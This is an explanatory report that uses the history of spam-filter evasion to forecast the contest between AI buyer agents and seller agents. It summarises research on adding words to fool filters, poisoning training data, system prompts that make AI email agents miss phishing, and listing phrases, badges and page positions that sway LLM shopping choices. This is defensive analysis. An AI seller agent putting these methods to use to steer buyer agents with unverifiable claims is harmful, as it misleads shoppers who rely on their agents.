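# What email spam filtering predicts for AI buyer agents facing seller agents

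## Background: email spam filters and AI agents that buy and sell

A spam filter is software that delivers the email a person probably wants and diverts the rest. A buyer agent is an AI system that searches, compares, negotiates or buys on a consumer's behalf. Both deal with strangers who want the person's attention or money, and who therefore have reason to learn how the software decides and adapt to it. Spammers have been adapting to filters for several decades. Buyer agents that can complete a purchase became consumer products only in 2025 and 2026, and sellers now use AI agents to write the listings and offers that buyer agents read. The history of spam is one of the few long records that could be used to forecast how the contest between buyer and seller agents will go, provided the two contests are alike in the ways that matter.

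### Why email needed filters

Email's basic delivery protocol, SMTP, dates from 1982, when the network was small and its users were mostly researchers. It lets any mail server send a message to any other. The sender fills in the "from" address, and the original protocol doesn't check it. Each extra message costs almost nothing to send, so a campaign can be profitable even if only one recipient in many thousands buys. Spammers therefore have no reason to guess who might be interested, unlike companies that advertise by post, which have to pay for printing and stamps.

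People disagree about what counts as spam. In *“In vivo” spam filtering*, an early paper on spam filtering in practice, Fawcett defines spam narrowly as unsolicited commercial email from someone the recipient does not know. Google's engineers defined it much more broadly for Gmail, as "anything unwanted by the user", according to Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen's *The War Against Spam*, an account of Gmail's filter in its early years. Under that definition, the same newsletter can be spam for one subscriber and welcome mail for another, so the filter has to classify mail separately for each user.

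Whatever the definition, a filter can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a wanted message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is an unwanted message that gets through. Fawcett argues that false positives are usually far worse: a stray advertisement causes slight irritation, while a lost message may be an important one that vanishes without trace. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the filter puts the probability that a message is spam at *p*. Delivering it has an expected cost of *p* times the harm of a false negative. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false positive. Blocking is the better choice only when

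*p* > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

If blocking a legitimate message is ten times as bad as delivering spam, a ratio Fawcett uses for illustration, the filter should block a message only when the probability that it is spam is above about 0.91. One early filter he cites required 0.999, which is equivalent to counting a blocked legitimate message as 999 times as bad as delivered spam. Only the recipient knows the right ratio, and most recipients have never thought about it.

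Defenders have taken three approaches. First, they look for words, links and formatting that are common in spam. Second, they judge senders by their record. According to Taylor and colleagues, Gmail counted the spam and the wanted mail coming from each internet address and domain, and immediately labelled messages from the worst sources as spam. This approach requires knowing who the sender is, which led to later standards for sender authentication, or technical proof that a message comes from the domain it names. Third, defenders try to make abuse unprofitable by raising the cost of sending or cutting off spammers' revenue. Spammers respond to even modest costs. When free email services made new users solve a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups, spammers got other people to solve the puzzles, some of them paid and others unaware of what they were helping with.

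The security company Kaspersky, in its annual review published in early 2025, classed about 47% of the world's email in 2024 as spam, but most people see very little of it. Google said in 2023 that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. That percentage deserves some caution, because a company can count only the spam it eventually recognises, and the figure leaves out wanted mail that was lost. Broadly, neither spammers nor filters have won, but the inbox remains usable. A few large mailbox providers (the companies, such as Google and Microsoft, that receive and filter email for users) do most of the sorting, and small senders have lost much of their control over whether their mail arrives.

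### What the agents do

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define an AI agent as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts for a human principal, who may be a consumer or a business. They expect demand for agents to come from the tedious parts of trade: searching, screening, collecting quotes, negotiating and scheduling.

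A buyer agent reads its user's request, what it knows of the user's tastes, and the material that sellers and reviewers have put online. It writes search queries, messages sellers, recommends products to the user and fills in checkout forms. It controls which products the user hears about and, with permission, the payment. A seller agent is an AI system that writes listings, sets offers or negotiates on a seller's behalf. It reads the catalogue, stock levels, sales figures and any messages from buyers. It controls the wording and, within limits that the seller sets, the price. It can influence the buyer agent's choice only through what that agent reads. A buyer agent's loyalty is how far its choices serve its user rather than a seller, a platform or the agent's own maker.

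Suppose someone asks an agent for a quiet vacuum cleaner under $200 that will arrive by Friday. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, draws up a plan for such a request and acts on it once the user authorises it (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). A separate agent, Sentinel, checks that Muse does nothing online that the user has not approved. The buyer agent searches, opens perhaps a few dozen listings, and compares prices, noise levels and delivery dates. A seller agent's work matters at this stage, and Semafor reported in June 2026 that sellers are already reorganising around agents that read product descriptions instead of looking at photos. If the seller allows bargaining, the two agents may also exchange messages about price. The buyer agent then settles on one vacuum cleaner, or a short list, for the user to approve.

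Agents can handle payment in one of two ways. Some use the shop's web pages as a person would, adding the item to the cart and filling in the forms. Others use a commerce protocol, a shared technical format that gives the agent access to the shop's checkout. PYMNTS's *From Search to Checkout, AI Agents Rewrite Retail’s Rules* reports that when OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in 2025, users confirmed the details and pressed a "Buy" button inside the chat, while the merchant remained responsible for fulfilment, returns and service. Either way, the user may never open the seller's page or the pages of sellers that weren't chosen.

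### How much agents bought in late 2026

Published figures for AI shopping over the 2026 holiday week range from $20 million to more than $75 billion, mainly because they measure different things. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a tracker for the Black Friday and Cyber Monday weekend from the fraud-prevention company Forter, distinguishes three measures. AI-influenced sales are purchases in which AI played any part. AI-referred traffic consists of people who click through to a shop from an AI assistant. Agent-placed orders are purchases that the agent itself completes.

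The broadest measure, sales that AI influences, gives the largest numbers. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in the week to Cyber Monday, or 21% of the total, according to the Chinese business outlet TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) recorded 91% more visits from AI sources to US retail sites than on the previous Cyber Monday. Those visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, up from 17% a year earlier. Adobe doesn't give AI's share of visits, but Bain's *Agentic AI in Retail*, an undated consultancy brief, puts it at up to a quarter of referral traffic for some retailers and under 1% of their total traffic.

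Orders that agents place themselves are growing very fast from a very small base. Forter counted 197 times as many on its merchant network between November 26 and 30 as in the 2025 peak season, but it publishes no absolute numbers, so the 2025 count could have been only a handful. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. In the week to November 29, Meta's Muse placed 53% of agent orders on the network, xAI's Grok 19%, ChatGPT 18%, an agent called Instinct 6%, and OpenAI's separate ChatGPT Agent and Google's agent 2% each. About 80% of that week's agent orders went through shops' ordinary pages and 20% through a protocol. The ordinary pages' share was only 15% in early September, before the arrival of Muse, which uses them.

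AI agents do not yet dominate online shopping. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2025. Stripe is a payment company whose digital wallet connects AI assistants to users' bank accounts. Its payments of all kinds over the same days came to $40 billion, so agents accounted for about one dollar in 2,000. Stripe's figures cover only part of the market, and its head of economic research pointed out that the technology was three months old.

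Trust seems to be part of the reason. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites a survey in which 54% of adults used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. Many shoppers also use the retailer's own assistant. After the 2025 season, EMARKETER noted that more shoppers used retailers' built-in tools, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky, than ChatGPT or Perplexity. Those tools advise the buyer but serve the seller's platform, and a personal inbox has no close parallel to this.

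### Matching the parts

| Email | Agent shopping | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer | Seller whose listings or agent deceive buyer agents | The seller may have a real product and a legal business |
| Legitimate marketer | Seller that promotes its goods accurately | Honest promotion can still distort a choice |
| Mailbox provider | Company that runs the buyer agent | It chooses and may pay, as well as sorting |
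| Recipient | User | The user has asked for offers |
| Message | Listing, offer or negotiating message | One text mixes needed facts with persuasion |
| Spam report | Return, complaint or bad review | It comes after the purchase and covers only the product bought |

The right-hand column comes down to four differences, and each makes the buyer agent's job harder than the filter's.

A buyer agent cannot simply block sellers, because it needs the prices, dimensions and delivery dates they provide. Email defenders could always block senders. Fawcett recounts that in 2002, when unprotected mail servers in Asia were relaying a flood of spam, some internet providers briefly refused all email from certain countries there. This cut off innocent people, but everyone else's email still worked. A buyer agent has to read what sellers write, and the same sentence may call a vacuum cleaner the nation's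 favourite and give its noise level. The agent has to discount the praise while still using the noise level.

Most sellers are lawful businesses with goods that some people want. The best-known spam of the early 2000s sold pills or asked for help moving a fortune out of Nigeria, and a filter could treat whole categories of mail as worthless. Gmail's engineers had more trouble with bulk mail that only some users wanted, which Taylor and colleagues list among the hard cases. Nearly every listing in a shop is like that bulk mail, wanted by some buyers and not by others. A buyer agent therefore usually has to decide how much weight to give a seller's claims, and seldom whether to exclude the seller altogether.

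Sellers can also often see which offers won, because a successful listing produces an order. Spammers had to work to find out whether their messages arrived, and mailbox providers tried to keep it that way. Taylor and colleagues explain that sorting the spam folder by how suspicious each message looked would have encouraged users to rescue wanted mail, but would also have been very useful to spammers testing their deliveries. Some agents now sign their requests to prove who they are. This helps shops tell customers from hostile bots, and presumably also lets a seller agent measure which wording works on which buyer agent. A seller doesn't see the rival offers it lost to, but its feedback is still much better than what spammers had. Shahidi and colleagues expect the incentive to exploit agents' decision rules to grow as agents take on more of the market.

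Users rarely see the offers their agent rejected, so they cannot report its mistakes as they report spam. Even with email, many Gmail users seldom or never pressed the report button, and a large number hardly ever looked in the spam folder for wanted messages. But they could look there, whereas a shopper whose agent passed over a quieter and cheaper vacuum cleaner has no such folder to check, and the one that arrives probably works well enough. If the shopper sent it back, the agent's maker would learn that the product disappointed, but not what else was on offer. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher warn that a biased algorithm may be much harder to detect and contest than a biased salesperson. The same applies to an unbiased agent that a seller has fooled.

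## How spammers change their messages to pass a filter

To fool a filter, a spammer needs some idea of how the filter scores messages. The naive Bayes filter, the standard design of the early 2000s, is simple enough to work through by hand, and researchers used it to develop much of the theory of evasion.

### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

The filter learns from messages that people have already labelled as spam or legitimate. It counts how often each word appears in the two groups, and the ratio of the two frequencies measures how strongly that word points to spam. Multiplying the ratios for all the words in a new message, together with the overall odds of spam, gives the odds that this message is spam. Filters use logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

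log-odds of spam = log(P(spam) ÷ P(legitimate)) + the sum, over the words in the message, of log(P(word | spam) ÷ P(word | legitimate)).

Suppose "mortgage" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. It adds the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0, to a message's score. If "meeting" appears in 2% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, it adds the logarithm of 0.2, or about −1.6. The filter blocks any message whose total score is above a threshold. If blocking a legitimate message is ten times as bad as letting spam through, as assumed earlier, the cut-off probability is 0.91 and the threshold is the logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the filter blocks a message whose only scored word is "mortgage", because its score is 3.0. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 1.4, and the message gets through.

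A naive Bayes filter is "naive" because it treats every word as separate evidence. The word "meeting" counts as much in a mortgage advertisement as in a note from a colleague, so a spammer can leave the advertisement unchanged and add enough words common in legitimate email to outweigh it.

### The game between spammer and filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the contest as a game between the filter and the spammer. The filter gains from each correct verdict and loses from each error, most of all when it blocks a legitimate message. The spammer gains when spam gets through but loses something with every change to the message, largely because a heavily disguised advertisement is less persuasive and sells less.

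The spammer looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the email's score down to the threshold. Finding the exact set can take a very long time, but finding a good approximation took less than 5 milliseconds per email when the spammer could only add words. The spammer then makes the changes only if they cost less than the gain from getting through.

For example, a spammer might have a message that scores 3.5 above the filter's threshold. Each innocent word added lowers the score by 1.2. The spammer gains 4 if the message gets through, but loses 1 for each added word. Two words lower the score by only 2.4, but three lower it by 3.6, so the spammer adds three and comes out ahead by 1. If the filter changes so that the message starts 6 above the threshold, four words lower the score by only 4.8, and the spammer needs five. Adding five words would still get the message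 through, but it would leave the spammer worse off by 1.

If the filter raised the gap only by lowering its threshold by 2.5, it would block mail at a spam probability of about 0.45 instead of 0.91, and would throw away some messages that were more likely legitimate than not. Adding innocent words would also stop being worthwhile for the spammer if each word removed only 0.8, because closing the original gap of 3.5 would then take five words. The same would happen if each word cost the spammer 1.5, because three words would cost 4.5, more than the message is worth.

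Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that accounts for disguised spam. For each incoming message, it identifies the spam messages that a spammer could have turned into this one, assuming the spammer picks the disguise that takes the least effort. It adds up the probabilities of those originals to get the probability that a spam message would arrive in this form. The filter therefore rates a message with just enough innocent words to pass the old filter as more suspicious than before. Obvious spam that the spammer would have disguised is now less likely to arrive unchanged, so the filter rates a legitimate message that resembles it as less suspicious.

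They tested the filter on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer had a budget of 20 units per message, enough to add 20 words, add 200 characters or replace 20 words with synonyms. The table gives the number of spam messages that got through when a blocked legitimate message carried a penalty of 10.

| Spammer's tactic | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the anticipating filter |
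|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, paying by the character | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to defeat the ordinary filter completely. The anticipating filter undid almost all the damage from added words, and it blocked no legitimate messages in that test, while the ordinary filter blocked two. It did less well against synonyms, which replace the words that identify a message as spam.

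These results assume that each side knows all the other's parameters. The spammer knows the weight of every word, and the filter knows what each change costs the spammer and how much a delivered message is worth. The results also assume that the spammer doesn't realise the filter is anticipating its changes. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged that full knowledge is unlikely in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess.

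The game also ran for many rounds, with the spammer learning from the filter's latest classifications. In the version where spammers add words, the filter's performance never settled and swung back and forth between two levels. Once spammers use an innocent word heavily, the retrained filter counts it as a sign of spam. Spammers then drop the word, it becomes rare in spam, and the next filter counts it as innocent again.

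Spam-filtering researchers had already listed shopping as a similar contest, because merchants kept changing their websites to stop shopbots, early price-comparison programs, from extracting information. Fawcett used the same example. Those merchants were trying to hide their prices from software. Many sellers now want software to read their pages and choose their products, so they are more like spammers trying to get past a filter.

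### Finding a filter's weak points

Real spammers don't know the filter's weights, but they can learn a lot by experiment. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume full knowledge and asked how much an attacker could learn by sending test messages to an account that the filter protects. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, then changes words one at a time until the verdict flips, which gives two nearly identical messages on either side of the threshold. The attacker can then add a word to the one that is barely spam to test whether that word helps it get through. In more than half of the successful runs, the resulting disguise needed at most 17% more word changes than the smallest possible one, and the worst needed 50% more. Some runs failed at the start because the attacker never found such a pair. This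 happened in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, another common type of filter that also adds up word weights.

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper by Lowd and Meek, measured how many words a spammer would need to add to a message to get it past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, apparently because spammers were already using them. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and anyone could find them from public text. With the best such list, adding 112 words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and adding 149 got half past maximum entropy. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed far fewer words. For naive Bayes,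 the number fell to 59 after about 3,000 tests and to 29 after about 62,000. Maximum entropy was the more accurate filter when nobody was attacking it, but after about 69,000 tests an attacker needed only 9 words to get past it at the same rate.

So much testing is worthwhile only if the filter protects many people. Lowd and Meek say that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if the resulting word list then gets 10 million emails through, but that even 10,000 may be too many against a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. A filter with more users has more data to learn from, but spammers also gain more by defeating it. The same should hold for buyer agents, especially if a few of them place most of the orders.

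One defence is to train a filter in which words can only count towards spam, never against it, so that adding words cannot help a message get through. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) tested this on two collections of mail. An attacker who knew the weights of an ordinary filter could get every spam message through by adding seven words on the first collection and four on the second. Adding words did not work against the restricted filter, but accuracy on normal mail fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on the first collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the second, because the filter ignored all evidence that a message was legitimate. This trade-off would be harder for a buyer agent. An email filter can deliver any message that shows no sign of spam, but a buyer agent has to choose one vacuum cleaner out of many, which requires evidence in a product's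 favour.

### Retraining and the corruption of training data

Lowd and Meek considered some other defences and found only frequent retraining effective, because an innocent word then stops helping spam get through soon after spammers start to overuse it. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could hide the words in ordinary paragraphs or, as Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005, have a language model write sentences around them. A filter could also give inconsistent verdicts to confuse spammers who test it, but they could repeat each test and average the results.

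Lowd and Meek tested how well retraining restores a filter after an attack. Before retraining, attacks using words found through test messages made a naive Bayes filter block 63% to 87% less spam, depending on the word list, and made a maximum entropy filter block almost none. After retraining on examples of the attacks, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. But the attackers kept using the same word lists and had no chance to find new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

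Filters need retraining even when spammers aren't responding to them. In an archive of spam from 2002, Fawcett found that "Nigeria" and "assistance" became common within one week, when the Nigerian money scam spread, and that "Christmas" surged late in the year. Spam advertising playing cards with pictures of Iraq's most wanted men surged in April 2003 and quickly subsided, and most of the words peculiar to it soon lost their value as evidence. The proportion of spam in one person's mail also ranged from 32% to 90% within a month, which changes the first term in the filter's sum. Dalvi and colleagues warn that methods for tracking such drift are not enough against spammers, because those methods don't allow for changes that the filter itself provokes.

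Retraining also lets attackers influence the filter, because they can write some of its training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues sent a filter spam filled with words from legitimate mail. The filter correctly learned that these messages were spam, so it began to treat their ordinary words as signs of spam. When the attack messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. At that error rate, many users would turn the filter off, and the spammer's other messages would get through. But the attack messages were long. Each could contain tens of thousands of words, and when they made up 2% of the messages, they held more than six times as much text as all the original mail.

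Nelson and colleagues describe a narrower version of the attack that is closer to what a seller might want. A contractor sends spam containing the names of rival firms, their products and their staff, so that the customer's filter blocks the rivals' bids. In a test on 20 target messages, an attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in each one changed the filter's classification of 60% of the messages. A buyer agent that learned from complaints or reviews might be open to a similar attack.

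The researchers' best defence trained the filter with and without each new message and rejected messages that made it noticeably worse. This caught every message in the broad attack without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against the narrow attack because the damage would appear only when the rival's bid arrived. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an earlier proposal to give little weight to common words, which anyone could add, and more to words from the recipient's own vocabulary that an outsider was unlikely to know.

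### Newer filters and AI-written spam

Neural network filters consider word order and context, so in principle a few stray innocent words should affect them less. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, tested six such filters on mail from the energy company Enron. The filters classified 97% to 99% of unaltered messages correctly. In the worst attack, the researchers replaced the words most typical of spam with a marker for an unknown word, and the accuracy of two filters fell to 55%. Adding legitimate-looking sentences left five filters above 91% but reduced the sixth to 59%.

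The worst figures overstate the danger because a real spammer can't delete the sales pitch and still sell anything. Changes that preserve the meaning are a fairer test. Replacing words with synonyms left all six filters above 93%, whereas in 2004 it got most of the spam past the naive Bayes filter. Filters have probably improved, but the recent result is also partly due to many of the chosen words having no synonym.

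AI can rewrite the entire message instead of replacing single words. Hotoğlu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. Five of the filters classified 32% to 46% of them correctly, and the sixth, which had already been trained on a large body of general text, classified 71% correctly. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so good disguise alone can't explain the scores below that. The filters had been trained on Enron's old office mail, and AI-written messages of both kinds probably looked very different from it.

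Filters trained on different data have done much better. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reviews earlier work on phishing, in which the sender poses as someone trustworthy to steal money or information. One detector was trained only on older phishing and harmless mail, yet it scored 91% on 333 AI-written phishing emails. The score combines how much phishing a detector catches with how often its alarms are right. Another detector identified almost 99% of AI-written phishing. AI-written text therefore doesn't defeat filters in general, but AI does make it easier to reword a message thoroughly, and changing the incriminating words was the tactic that the anticipating filter of 2004 handled worst.

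Spammers of the early 2000s wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or put invisible code inside words. Filter developers responded by stripping out these additions and counting them as further evidence of spam. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) still uses spelling correction and word splitting to undo such tricks before its model classifies the message.

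Language models can also filter email. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two models on a collection of 3,300 real emails and 19,800 AI-made variants. Without special training, the models were good at recognising phishing but struggled to separate spam from valid mail, a distinction that depends on what the recipient wants. Most of a buyer agent's work also depends on what its user wants.

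The written instructions that a language model follows can also be a weakness. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) examined how an operator's instructions affect an AI email agent's ability to catch phishing. Under the worst instructions tested, agents failed more than 97% of the time, while people in simulated phishing campaigns fall for about 9% to 20% of the messages. The comparison is harsh because the researchers had searched for instructions that would make the agents fail. Still, the instructions were valid ones that an operator could have used, so the operator would have to test the instructions as well as retrain the model.

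### What the evasion record predicts for buyer agents

For more than twenty years, defenders have found patterns in spam text, spammers have changed the text, and defenders have retrained their filters. Filters have improved, and each update helps until spammers adapt to it. But a defence that inspects only content needs continual updates, because the sender controls the content.

Whether a filter can do better depends on which features it uses. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, modelled a contest in which the attacker takes a penalty for altering a feature and the filter then adjusts. They looked for the equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its own behaviour alone. The table compares three simulated features, whose starting error rates follow from the distributions they assumed.

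| Cost of faking the feature | Error rate at the start | Error rate at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 23% |
| 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

The feature that worked best at the start cost nothing to fake, and it ended up the worst. The feature that cost the most to fake kept its error rate but was never very informative. The feature with a cost in between ended up the best, so a good feature has to tell the two groups apart as well as being costly to fake. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues give the example of software that secretly sends spam from other people's computers. A detector can count each machine's outgoing messages, and the spammer can always evade it by sending fewer, but then earns less. They also suggest that a lender can make a false claim of home ownership costly by verifying it.

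For buyer agents, defences based only on a listing's wording are likely to go through repeated cycles of evasion and repair, and these cycles may well be faster than in email. Spammers can disguise a message only so far, because it still has to persuade the person who reads it. If only the buyer agent reads the listing, a seller can add text aimed at the agent without putting off human customers, so each added phrase costs almost nothing. In the worked example, if each phrase cost 0.1 instead of 1, five of them would cost only 0.5, and evasion would be worthwhile even with the gap at 6. Sellers can also test their wording easily if they have access to the same agent that shoppers use. Agent makers can automate their own tests and retraining too, so faster cycles don't necessarily mean that sellers win.

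Defences should last longer when they use evidence that a dishonest seller would have to pay to imitate. Anyone can write that a vacuum cleaner is quiet, but an independent noise test, an enforceable promise of a refund or a long record of honest sales is harder to fake. This forecast would be wrong if an agent that read only the text of listings, and had learned just once to disregard empty praise, still resisted such praise after sellers had spent a year adapting to that agent.

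## How seller wording changes what a buyer agent chooses

A seller has a reason to add a phrase to a listing only if the phrase changes what buyer agents choose. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured this by having language models choose between products and varying the wording, price or position on the page. The most precise experiment expressed the effect of a phrase in money.

### The price of a phrase

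Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, studied cues, meaning phrases or badges in a listing that can move a choice. They showed a model two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. The prompt said that a customer wanted to buy headphones, for instance, and asked which of the two the model would recommend. The researchers then raised the price of the product with the cue in steps, up to 26% above the price of the other. A cue's price-equivalent is the premium at which the model chooses the product with the cue only half the time. If S(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model chooses that product at a premium of *g*, then

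price-equivalent = the smallest *g* for which S(*g*) ≤ ½.

The researchers tested only eight premiums (0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26%), so they estimated the values in between by drawing a straight line between neighbouring results. Suppose a model chooses the product with the cue in 54% of trials at a premium of 12%, and in 30% at a premium of 18%. Along that line, the share falls by 4 percentage points for each extra point of premium, so it reaches 50% at a premium of 13%.

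Language models tend to favour the option listed first, so the product with the cue came first in exactly half the trials. Each product in a pair also carried the cue equally often. Six of the product pairs were headphones and six were coffee machines, with 24 trials for each pair at each price. The full audit had 113,472 trials on seven models.

Earlier studies mostly reported how often a cue wins when prices are equal. That figure doesn't show how much cues differ in strength, because almost anything can break a tie between identical products. At equal prices, GPT-4o, the 2024 OpenAI model on which the researchers ran their full set of cues, nearly always chose headphones with an added neutral sentence over headphones without one, and always chose headphones described as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers". But a premium of about 2% was enough to cancel the effect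 of the neutral sentence, while the best-seller claim took a premium of about 13%, or roughly $17 on a $130 item. Six kinds of added sentence won at least 95% of trials at equal prices, and the premiums needed to cancel their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

A seller who wants to charge more would care about how much a cue is worth in price, and ranking cues by choice rate can even put them in the wrong order. "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of trials at equal prices but was worth only 1.6% in price. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" won 72% of trials against a listing that said 1 out of 10 buyers returns it, yet was worth 22.3%.

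The table gives price-equivalents for headphones as a percentage of the base price. In addition to the seven models, the researchers tested Jev, which outputs a probability for each option instead of text.

| Sentence in the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
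| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| #1 best-selling, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 | 0 or less | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Vague praise and claims of scarcity were worth almost nothing with any of these models, although scarcity is a standard tactic on human shoppers. Large sales figures and expert endorsements were worth much more with some of them. The endorsement's relevance also mattered with GPT-4o. A recommendation from experts in the right field was worth 21.6%, while one from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine. The added length of a listing explains little of this, because the 10,000-customer claim was still worth 10.6% when the other product carried a neutral sentence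 of the same length.

### When following a cue is a mistake

The researchers stipulated that every cue was true, so a model that followed one was not necessarily wrong. If 100,000 people really bought the same headphones, that is some evidence that the headphones are good, and a sensible person might pay a little more for them. But the models had no way to check the claim, so it would have had the same effect if the seller had made it up.

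GPT-4o accepted a price 22% higher with the statement "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". It had no good reason to, because the two statements give the same information. Rewriting a percentage as a fraction had no effect on GPT-4o, so this wasn't a general weakness with numbers. Llama 3.3 70B and Jev treated the two statements about returns as equivalent.

A low price-equivalent can mean either that a cue has little pull or that the AI model is very sensitive to price. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, the preference for the product with the cue is *a* − *bg*, where *a* is the cue's pull, *b* is the AI model's sensitivity to price and *g* is the premium. The price-equivalent is the premium at which the AI model is equally likely to choose either product, which is *g* = *a* ÷ *b*. If a cue has the same pull on two AI models but one is twice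 as sensitive to price, that one's price-equivalent is half as large. Buecheler and colleagues attribute Claude Sonnet's price-equivalent of 1.6% for an expert endorsement to high price sensitivity. At equal prices it chose the endorsed headphones most of the time, but it switched when another pair was slightly cheaper.

Amazon's Nova Micro, by contrast, kept choosing the product labeled a best-seller even when it cost more than twice as much as the other product. But when two products were identical and one cost 10% more, it chose the more expensive one 44% of the time. Price had so little effect on its choices that we can't infer much about the effect of the best-seller claim from the first result.

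The exact percentages are less reliable than the broad ranking of cues. Rephrasing the question moved GPT-4o's results for strong cues by up to about 8 points, and the 10,000-customer claim was worth from 10% to more than 26% depending on the pair of headphones. The test also left out searching, reading reviews and comparing more than two products. The models are old by late-2026 standards, so the dollar figures are poor estimates for the agents people use now. The researchers released their prompts and code so that others can repeat the test on any new model.

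### Position, badges and small edits in a simulated shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a more realistic test called ACES. Their buyer agent looked at a mock shop page showing eight products from real Amazon listings, in two rows of four, and put one in the cart. The prompt asked for a good product for a typical person. For each of eight product categories, the researchers generated 500 pages, shuffling the products, changing prices and ratings, and randomly adding badges. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

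They then fitted a standard economic model of choice. It gives each product a score, which adds up the effects of its position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews. The chance that the agent picks a product is

exp(its score) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all eight products.

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop adds 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies the odds of selection by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. For example, the badge raises a 10% chance of selection to 24%. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of price lowers the score by 1.62, so the seller of a product with the badge can multiply its price by exp(1.06 ÷ 1.62), or about 1.92, before the increase cancels the badge's effect.

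| Change to a product that the agent picks 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that cancels the "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |

These price rises are far larger than anything GPT-4o accepted in the price-equivalent audit. Differences between the two set-ups probably explain much of the gap. In the audit, the two products were otherwise identical, so a small difference in price stood out. In ACES, the products differed in brand, features and price, and the badge came from the shop instead of the seller. A price-equivalent therefore applies to the kind of choice in which it was measured, and a seller can't assume it will be the same in another shop.

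Agents were slightly less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag. A seller might still gain from advertising, because an advertisement can also get the product a better place on the page, and position had a very large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the top row offset roughly a doubling of its price.

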